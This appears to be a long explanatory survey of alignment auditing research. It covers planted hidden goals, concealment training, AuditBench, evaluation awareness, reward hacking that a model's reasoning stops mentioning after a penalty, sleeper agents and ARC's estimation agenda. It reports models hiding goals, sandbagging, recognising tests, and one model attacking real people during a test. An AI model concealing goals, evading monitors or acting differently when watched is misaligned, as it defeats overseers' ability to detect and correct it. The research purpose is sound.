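| Writing the start of its answer | Occasional remarks about taking care not to mention reward models |
| Sparse autoencoders | Learned features that respond to training text about reward-model biases |

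The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until it found one linked to the biases. Anthropic later found that searching for training documents similar to the same sentence worked equally well, without using the model. This weakened the early impression that the autoencoder offered a way to extract knowledge the model was hiding.

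The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a particular behaviour. A document search based on the chocolate omelette returned only recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model biases. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

The game involved only four teams and one model, so it cannot show how much each method or type of access contributed. The team without training data might have failed for other reasons, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. Still, an outside auditor who cannot see a developer's training data is in a similar position to the team that failed.

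### What concealment training changes

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used the same documents to plant the same goal in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an open model on which other researchers can repeat the experiment. They replaced the reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains a model to prefer one of two replies. This model also exploited biases that its training on replies had left out. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring replies generalised less well, so the training method partly determines whether a model learns a broad goal or a list of habits.

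Before concealment training, an automated questioner often got the model to reveal its goal. Afterwards, the model almost never confessed, even when the questioner knew the secret or could write the start of the model's answers. It kept exploiting the biases at about the same rate, so it still had the goal it had been trained to conceal.

Concealment training also defeated two methods that had worked a little in Anthropic's game. In the first, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's, since a chatbot trained to keep a secret as the assistant may not keep it when writing as someone else. This method revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples from Anthropic's model. The second method, in which the model completes a description of an assistant with strange behaviours, revealed such information in 11.4% of samples. In the replication, both rates were close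 to zero after concealment training.

A sparse autoencoder still revealed one feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases, for example by adding film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. The feature was also active on the documents about reward models. In the original Llama model, however, it was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text. An auditor who did not already know about the planted goal might have ignored it, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this with an auditing game.

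### Automated auditors

Human teams can play each game only once, because they then know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. Another agent writes tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to.

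Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest set of models with planted behaviours, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including a preference for Russia's interests, made-up citations and a wish for users to become emotionally attached. They made two versions for each behaviour, one trained on 3,000 example conversations (mixed with as many ordinary ones) and the other on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. They then trained two copies of each version to resist confessing, one on evasive replies alone and the other with a penalty for confessing as well. This gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

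The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, writing as the user, or starting the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
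| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. The helper model wrote many varied prompts for each tool, which the agent rarely did itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used text completion. A tool that can reveal the behaviour helps little if the auditor doesn't use it well.

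Some tools drew the agent away from better lines of inquiry. Models that the researchers pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those instead. Petri's scenarios mostly offered chances for high-stakes sabotage. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it only chatted. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60.

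The agent also misread good evidence. One planted behaviour was to become much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and evasive replies, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on example conversations and penalised for confessing. On those latter models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

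Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easiest group. This result reflects the planting method as much as the tool, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour can produce similar documents when it completes text.

Tools that read or change a model's internals, including activation oracles, helped only on some targets. On the easiest group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the agent was looking for one model's bias against AI regulation, it found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with two of the tools that use a helper model. On models penalised for confessing, the agent did worse on average with the internal tools than with chat alone.

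These figures do not measure false alarms. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it could list nine wrong answers without penalty. Running an audit 16 times makes it more likely that one guess is right, but it also produces 160 guesses for someone to check.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included models without a planted goal. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This was an easier test than AuditBench because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their goal. Five models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

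Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, seems harder to detect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an auditing game in 2025 with ten methods for detecting it. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, reports that auditors who could only exchange text with the models could not identify the ones that were sandbagging.

### Planted goals and accidental ones

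A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. AuditBench cites earlier evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. An accidental goal could develop across many stages of training and leave more diffuse traces. There might also be no documents that reveal it, like those that revealed the planted goal in Anthropic's game.

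Other differences make planted goals harder to find. Researchers explicitly train most of these models to hide what they are doing, whereas an accidental goal may come without such training. But ordinary training could also teach a model to hide a goal if admitting to it earned low scores, and a more capable model might hide its goal better than Llama does. Nobody knows which planted models best represent future systems, which is a reason to test each tool on several kinds.

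Some planted behaviours may barely appear. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than the original Qwen model after allowing for sampling error. Only seven passed. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may be right but still be marked wrong. The paper's detection method worked on all seven that passed, but that success rate excludes the models with weak or inconsistent behaviours.

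AuditBench tests for habits as well as goals. A model that becomes more enthusiastic during a conversation isn't necessarily trying to achieve anything. Anthropic's chatbot is closer to the systems that worry safety researchers, because it applied its goal to biases it had never learned to exploit.

Bricken and colleagues report that their conversational agent also found behaviours in Claude 4 that no one had planted, including a tendency for conversations to end in a state of "spiritual bliss". This is some evidence that automated auditors can find unplanted tendencies that appear in ordinary conversation, but little evidence that they can find a goal that a model conceals.

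All of these test models are chatbots, so the results may transfer poorly to LawZero's Predictor. Auditors can bypass a chatbot's assistant character by asking it to write as the user, but a system that only gives probabilities has no such character. A closer test would train several predictors to underestimate one kind of harm, train others normally, and ask auditors which are biased and in what direction. The measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues would be worth trying because it adds up small biases over many answers.

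### When models recognise the test

An audit measures how a model behaves during the audit. If the model can tell the audit from ordinary use, it may behave differently in the two, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs of this problem, among others, in pre-release tests of new models. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

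A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic used a stricter measure, in which an AI investigator examines the model's internals and a judge looks for a link between awareness of a test and a choice the model makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The 96% and 43% figures come from different tests, so the gap between them does not show how often suspicion affects behaviour.

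Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it does not suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of audit runs, the audit will measure

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 5% = 1.16%

If it suspects a test in only 4% of ordinary use, the true rate there is

0.04 × 1% + 0.96 × 5% = 4.84%

The audit would underestimate the problem by a factor of four. To correct for this, auditors need the 1% and 5% figures, but only 4 runs in 100 would tell them anything about how the model behaves when it is unsuspicious. The forum post by cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how common awareness is but hardly estimating its effect on behaviour.

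Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. This resembles the "biased reasoning" that Anthropic found in its own incidents.

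Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation isn't real. A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation during a test could make the same mistake in real use.

More realistic tests are one partial remedy. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor instructions, tools and code from real deployments. The average score on their measure of how hard it is to distinguish audits from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. At least in these tests, the lack of realism had not been hiding much cheating, although some models might still have recognized the more realistic audits as tests.

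### When training targets the signal

Developers who can detect bad behaviour will be tempted to train the model against the detector. But that training can succeed by changing the signal the detector picks up without changing the behaviour.

A training run at Google shows how this can happen. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which the penalty for "reward hacking" also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, three things changed during training:

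- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start had become 126 by the end. Those mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while those not mentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a modest drop in shortcuts even though the total rose.

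In a comparable run where the written reasoning no longer affected the score, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Written reasoning is becoming a weaker signal even without such a penalty, because models need to write less of it, which leaves monitors less to read. In AISI's tests, 凤凰网 reports, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on these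 tests, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Training against a probe carries the same risk. If developers penalize a model whenever a deception probe gives a high score, the model can reduce the penalty by deceiving less or by representing deception in a way that the probe does not detect. Both changes can lower the penalty equally well, much as a direct translator and a human simulator could both fit ARC's training data. The second change is especially troublesome because the model's text can stay the same.

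The concealment experiments give indirect evidence about this risk. In the replication of Anthropic's game, penalising confessions removed the confessions but not the behaviour. In AuditBench, internal tools did worse than chat alone on the models penalised for confessing, by 3.5 percentage points for those trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations. That training penalised only what the models wrote, so it may have made their internals less informative to the agent as a side effect. This result does not show what would happen if developers penalised the internal signal itself.

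Using a probe to accept or reject finished models is safer than training against it, but also uses up some of its value. Suppose one training run in ten produces a deceptive model, and the probe catches 80% of them with no false alarms. If developers reject every model it flags, the share of deceptive models among those they accept falls from 10% to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

The selection has helped, but the probe has already missed every deceptive model that remains. Running the probe again on the accepted models would add no assurance. Developers therefore need at least one detector that they have not used for training or selection, preferably one that fails for different reasons than the probe.

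### What to record before trusting a clean result

The value of a clean result depends on how often the same audit finds goals that are known to exist. Suppose an auditor begins with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. Success rates from AuditBench then lead to very different conclusions:

| Case in AuditBench | Chance of finding the behaviour | Probability that it exists after a clean result |
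|---|---|---|
| Hardest group of models, average over tools | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| All models, chat only | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Easiest group of models, best tool | 86.6% | 1.5% |

In the hardest case, finding nothing barely changes the auditor's opinion. Since the auditor cannot know which planted models the real one resembles, the report should give the whole range of success rates. It should also record:

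- **The false-alarm rate**, measured on similar models without a planted goal.
- **The auditor's access**, including whether it covered the training data, the activations and earlier versions of the model.
- **The behaviours the audit looked for.** A search for sabotage may miss a model that agrees with every mistake its users make.
- **How often the model suspected a test**, in its writing and in its internals, and how its behaviour differed when it did.
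- **Every signal that developers used in training or selection.** A clean reading from one of these is weaker evidence than the same reading from an unused detector.
- **Any AI system that helped build or run the audit.** IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems for their own evaluations, which could give a misaligned model an opportunity to sabotage them.

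Auditors can estimate how much they miss when they study real behaviour, as well as when they look for planted goals. For a study of cheating, AISI tested its automated monitor on examples that people had found by hand. The monitor could still miss cases, so AISI reported the number of cheating attempts as a lower bound.

The audit can then form part of a larger argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and the training of the models in question. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

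## Failures too rare for testing to find

Even a careful audit covers a limited number of situations. Suppose a model acts badly on one input in a billion, and auditors test it on inputs drawn at random from ordinary use. The probability that a million tests all miss the failure is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.9%

| Random tests | Chance that all of them miss the failure |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.9% |
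| 100 million | 90.5% |
| 1 billion | 36.8% |
| 3 billion | 5.0% |

A service that handles a billion requests a day would still produce this failure about once a day. That rate would be excellent if the failure were a spelling mistake, but not if it were an attempt to disable human oversight.

Even a huge number of tests may also miss the failure if, as ARC warns, a highly intelligent system does not fall for them.

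### Searching for inputs that cause failure

In adversarial training, people or programs deliberately search for inputs on which the model fails. Developers then train the model to behave well on those inputs, and the search begins again on the new version.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by the safety group Redwood Research to make a system extremely reliable this way. A language model continued pieces of fiction, and a classifier rejected continuations in which somebody got hurt. Contractors looked for passages that fooled the classifier, sometimes with a tool that suggested wording changes. After the researchers trained the classifier on these passages, the average time to find a new one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

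On ordinary prompts, filtering with a strict threshold cut the share of injurious continuations from 2.4% to 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. The classifier reached this rate before adversarial training, which made no clear difference on ordinary prompts. In a follow-up later that year, Redwood wrote that its first account had been too positive. It had hoped for a system that never produced an injurious continuation as far as anyone could tell, but random sampling still turned up failures, some of them blatant.

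### When nobody can construct the input

Some failures have triggers that no search will find. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor today. Testers cannot write that prompt, even if they suspect the trigger exists.

Training on the wrong inputs can also make a hidden behaviour harder to notice. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a particular phrase. They then trained the models not to misbehave on prompts that had produced the behaviour without the phrase. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when they saw the phrase. The training had apparently taught them to recognise it more precisely.

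Paul Christiano proposed a way around this, and Hubinger developed it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "the model has seen the factors", without producing an input that creates it. An overseer with tools for inspecting the network then estimates how the model would behave. Training penalises

P(the situation arises) × P(the model acts unacceptably, given the situation)

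Researchers could describe such a situation by the internal state it would produce. If they could find the activations that represent having seen the factors, they could put the network into that state directly. The proposal needs inspection tools that can find the state and judge what follows from it.

Researchers have tested a simpler version, called latent adversarial training. A program searches for a small change to the network's activations that makes a bad output likely, and developers train the network to behave well despite it. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) found that this usually protected models against new kinds of attack better than training on altered inputs did. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2024) used a version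 aimed at specific harmful outputs, which helped remove planted behaviours without knowledge of their triggers.

The researchers still had to know which behaviour they wanted to remove. The method also limits the size of each change, and a real trigger might push the activations further or in another direction. The training may also guard against some activations that no real input can produce.

### Estimating a failure rate from structure

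ARC now works on estimating how often a network will fail without having to find a failure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from an adversarial training loop with three parts: a model M, a catastrophe detector C that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise, and a source of inputs D. One process adjusts D to raise

E[C(M(x))], averaged over inputs x from D

while another adjusts M to lower it. This average is the probability of a detected catastrophe, and random sampling can't measure it when catastrophes are rare. Calculating it some other way is called low-probability estimation.

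Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the structure of the model, detector and inputs shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Suppose a failure requires three conditions at once, each with probability 10⁻⁶. If the conditions are independent, the failure has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. If one hidden cause instead produced all three together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

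Early tests on language models gave mixed support for estimating the probability of rare outputs from a network's weights or activations. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that these white-box methods beat naive sampling but did worse than methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output.

Even a good estimate would only measure how often the detector outputs 1. If the model can fool the detector, the true rate of catastrophe may be far higher. ARC treats this as a separate problem.

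### Explanations for a program to read

This work grew out of ARC's attempt to elicit latent knowledge. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three tasks: formally defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for a model's important behaviours, and checking whether a given explanation accounts for a particular output.

A heuristic explanation is a formal account of why a computation behaves as it does, which a program can use to estimate the result. It is weaker than a proof because it assumes things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, uses the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two.

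Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about once in 196 cases. But if *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2, which doubles the estimate to one in 98. Correcting for divisibility by three lowers it to about one in 131, and continuing through the other primes gives roughly one in 145. This estimate requires no proof and agrees well with actual counts.

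ARC hopes to do the same for neural networks, on the principle that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. ARC says an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because only an estimation program has to read it. Most research on the internals of networks instead looks for a partial account that people can follow.

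Explanations could also support mechanism distinction, telling whether an output arose for the usual reason. In ARC's example of a diamond in a vault, the camera normally shows the diamond because light reflects off it. If a thief puts a perfect photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the image is the same, but the normal explanation no longer accounts for it. A program that detected this difference could raise an alarm without translating the predictor's concepts into human ones.

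False alarms are a serious worry because an unusual cause isn't always a bad one. If the owner replaced the camera's lens, for example, the picture would also have a new cause. More fundamentally, nobody has turned mechanism distinction into a precise conjecture. Michael Winer of ARC, speaking for himself in mid-2026, wrote that he could not "even begin to articulate" how detecting such anomalies would work, and that ARC had mostly set the problem aside while it studied how to explain networks at all.

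### The matching sampling principle

ARC's present work centres on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every network design there is an estimation program, and for every network of that design an explanation of roughly the network's own size or less, that together meet three conditions for any number of runs N:

- The program takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network N times.
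- Its squared error is at most the variance of the network's output divided by N, which is what averaging N random runs would give.
- It is "mechanistic", meaning that it reasons from the network's structure.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Winer's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic estimate never assumes unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and its known structure suggests an average output of zero. A program checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would still use zero for the unchecked inputs, because nothing in the known structure connects them to the 100 that were checked, so it would put the average at 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001.

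ARC argues that if the network really does output 1 every time, there is a short explanation for it, and the program should not give the answer without that explanation. This seems unreasonably strict, but it is useful against a deceptive model, whose good behaviour in tests is a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

A network's structure can also show which inputs are worth running. If a network takes 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, the explanation can identify those ten, and the program can then check all 1,024 combinations of them to get the exact average.

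An explanation could satisfy the three conditions by simply stating the average. To prevent this, ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. To find such an explanation, ARC proposes building it alongside the network during training, which would roughly double the compute required.

Watching a network's training may be necessary for analysing it, as well as convenient. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that, in practice, nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, ARC expects that nobody could analyse the finished network, but an observer might still record each piece of structure as training adds it.

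Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for the rarest failures. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ and a million runs, the principle allows a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵. A program that always answers "zero" has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, a thousand times smaller, but is useless for safety. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point with the example of a lock that almost never opens. ARC is relying on the further hope that a method able to match sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

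### Results on random and trained networks

ARC began with networks whose weights are random, as they are when training starts. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, gives a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network of successive layers, without running it.

The method works out how the inputs' statistics change from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron adds three times one input to four times another, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum has a variance of 3² + 4² = 25 and a standard deviation of 5. The neuron's average output is therefore

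5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

Later layers are harder because their inputs depend on one another and no longer follow exact bell curves. The method tracks these departures with cumulants, a family of statistics that begins with the mean, variance and covariance. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but usually improves the estimate.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but they often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware.

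The results on rare outputs matter more for safety. Using about as much arithmetic as N random runs, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. If N is a million, such an output occurs once in 100 million runs, so a million random runs would almost certainly miss it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers other random problems, including how often a random set of logical constraints is satisfied.

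Random networks have not learned anything, however, so they have nothing to hide. In a trained network, the departures that the method ignores can become the important ones. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, shows how hard even tiny trained networks are. Its best-studied examples find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Progress on estimating accuracy from the weights |
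|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate |

For the smallest network, researchers could work through every region of possible inputs. In the 432-parameter network, they identified several neurons that track the largest number so far, sometimes leaving out one position. They used this idea to design by hand a network that is 99% accurate. But they could not account for most of the trained network's other neurons, or for the errors in their approximations. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on the trained network, which is billions of times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

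### A contest open to sampling

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. Despite the name, they may use sampling. ARC strongly expected the best possible method to avoid sampling, but knew that its own approach broke down as networks got deeper.

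The first main phase used networks 32 layers deep and 256 neurons wide. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from one version of ARC's method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to a factor of 1.3 at 32 layers, where the method also became unstable. Small errors accumulated from layer to layer, and attempts to correct them midway often made the final estimate worse.

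Several entrants still used structural analysis to aid sampling. One group used it to sort neurons into those almost always off, those almost always on and those near the threshold, so that it could save its samples for the uncertain ones. The survey covers only what people chose to publish, so it leaves out the entrants at the top of the leaderboard, who published nothing.

For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers halved the depth and quadrupled the width, partly to make ARC's kind of method more competitive. The change is reasonable, since large language models are much wider than they are deep. But the first phase had shown that an advantage on shallow networks may disappear on deeper ones, even without the added complication of training.

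### What an explanation may take for granted

Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plan. ARC still recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi argues that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the deeper reasons lie in American history. Anyone explaining the network has to take such regularities as given. But if they may also take "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as given, they will miss the deception that the explanation is meant to reveal.

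Explaining too much is also a problem. A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never learned, and never reach the part that matters for safety. Matolcsi saw no good plan for directing the search.

Explanations that appeal to goals can also hide a failure. People expect food in a shop because competent staff want to stock the shelves, and they don't need to know how the staff do it. The same reasoning would not show that the diamond is still in the vault, because "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the diamond is there or not.

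A 2026 reply beneath Matolcsi's post, apparently by Christiano, says that ARC has since changed its position and now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, taking only facts about the data as given. For instance, it should be possible to calculate from a chess program's weights how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning against a given opponent. A method that prefers simple facts could assume "Obama follows Barack", which is a simple fact about text, but would not assume "this model always behaves nicely", because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself.

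The reply also says that ARC no longer needs to choose which behaviours to explain. A single explanation should describe all the structure the network learned, and the estimation program should handle unstructured details by spending more time on them. ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to model, and it hopes to settle this by learning whatever is needed to predict the network's training loss.

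This draws a much clearer line than the one Matolcsi criticised, but the reply acknowledges that the agenda is now more ambitious and that more of the difficulty lies in explaining trained networks. ARC has the least to show in that area. The reply also acknowledges that the plan does not guarantee the safety of an AI built by another AI.

### The plan in 2026

Winer's account for ARC describes the intended sequence:

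1. Watch training and record structure as the network acquires it.
2. Turn that structure into advice for an estimation program.
3. Combine the program with a description of the inputs the network will receive, and estimate the probability of catastrophe.
4. Train the network to lower the estimate.

The third step needs a description of real inputs, such as the requests people send to a chatbot. A network's weights don't reveal how often people ask for help with homework, so ARC would learn this from samples. Winer considers sampling acceptable here because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool overseers, as training may have shaped the network. The fourth step trains the network against the estimate, so the estimate must withstand the same pressure as a probe used in training.

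ARC has done little recent work on deciding what counts as a good outcome, which Winer calls the most neglected part of the agenda. He also says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he came back as executive director, describes the agenda as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network computes has a good explanation. He puts the chance below 50% that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

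## Using a predictor to check actions and to act

Before anyone deploys a network, ARC hopes to estimate how often it will cause a catastrophe. LawZero's guardrail makes an estimate about a single answer or action, just before it takes effect. The guardrail is the first practical use LawZero plans for its Predictor. The second is to build an agent, which deliberately brings goals back into the system.

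### How the guardrail decides

In a toy example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system handles the question in four steps:

1. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work.
2. The scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a named harm is if the user receives that figure. The answer is 30%.
3. It asks how likely the same harm is if the user receives nothing.
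4. It compares the two risks on the log-odds scale and withholds the figure if the difference reaches a threshold.

LawZero gives no number for the third step. If it is 1%, the excess log-odds are

ln(0.30 / 0.70) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75

With a threshold of 1, the scaffold would withhold the answer. Other invented cases show what the rule is strict about:

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Added probability | Excess log-odds | Decision |
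|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 29 points | 3.75 | Withhold |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.41 | Release |
| 30% | 40% | 10 points | 0.44 | Release |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.009 points | 2.30 | Withhold |

The rule is strict about rare harms and lenient about harms that are already likely. This suits a disaster such as the release of a pathogen, but it suits fraud less well because the third case would create far more victims than the fourth. Designers could add a second limit, on the rise in probability itself, which the rule defined by Bengio and colleagues does not include.

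Refusals can also reveal information. Suppose the guardrail shows users the estimate when a procedure has a 2% chance of working but withholds it when the chance is 55%. Someone who asks about many procedures can then tell from the refusals which ones are promising. To prevent this, the scaffold would have to refuse every question of that kind, whatever the answer.

The rule is cautious only when withholding an action is safe, and it often isn't. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave doctors without them. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs a conservative default action for such cases, and that the threshold needs separate analysis wherever doing nothing is risky.

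### Small risks that add up

Ten requests that each add 0.41 to the log-odds would all pass the check, but together they would raise a 1% risk to about 38%.

Showing the guardrail the history of earlier requests does not solve this. By the tenth request, the scaffold has already released the first nine answers, so the risk is 29% even if it withholds the tenth. Releasing the tenth raises the risk to 38%, which is again an excess of only 0.41.

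Bengio and colleagues suggest setting an allowance for the whole deployment and dividing it among the releases. With an allowance of 1 and a thousand releases, each release could use 0.001, enough to raise a 1% risk to about 1.001%. The Predictor's estimates would have to be extremely precise to enforce such a limit.

A running account would be more flexible, since it would let through two requests that add 0.41 each and refuse the third. But one hostile user could then exhaust the allowance for everyone, and separate accounts for each user would give people a reason to open several. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of scheme to future work.

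### Who names the harm and sets the threshold

The guardrail checks only for harms that people have specified. Bengio and colleagues want people to describe these harms in ordinary language, and want the Predictor to account for the different meanings a description could have.

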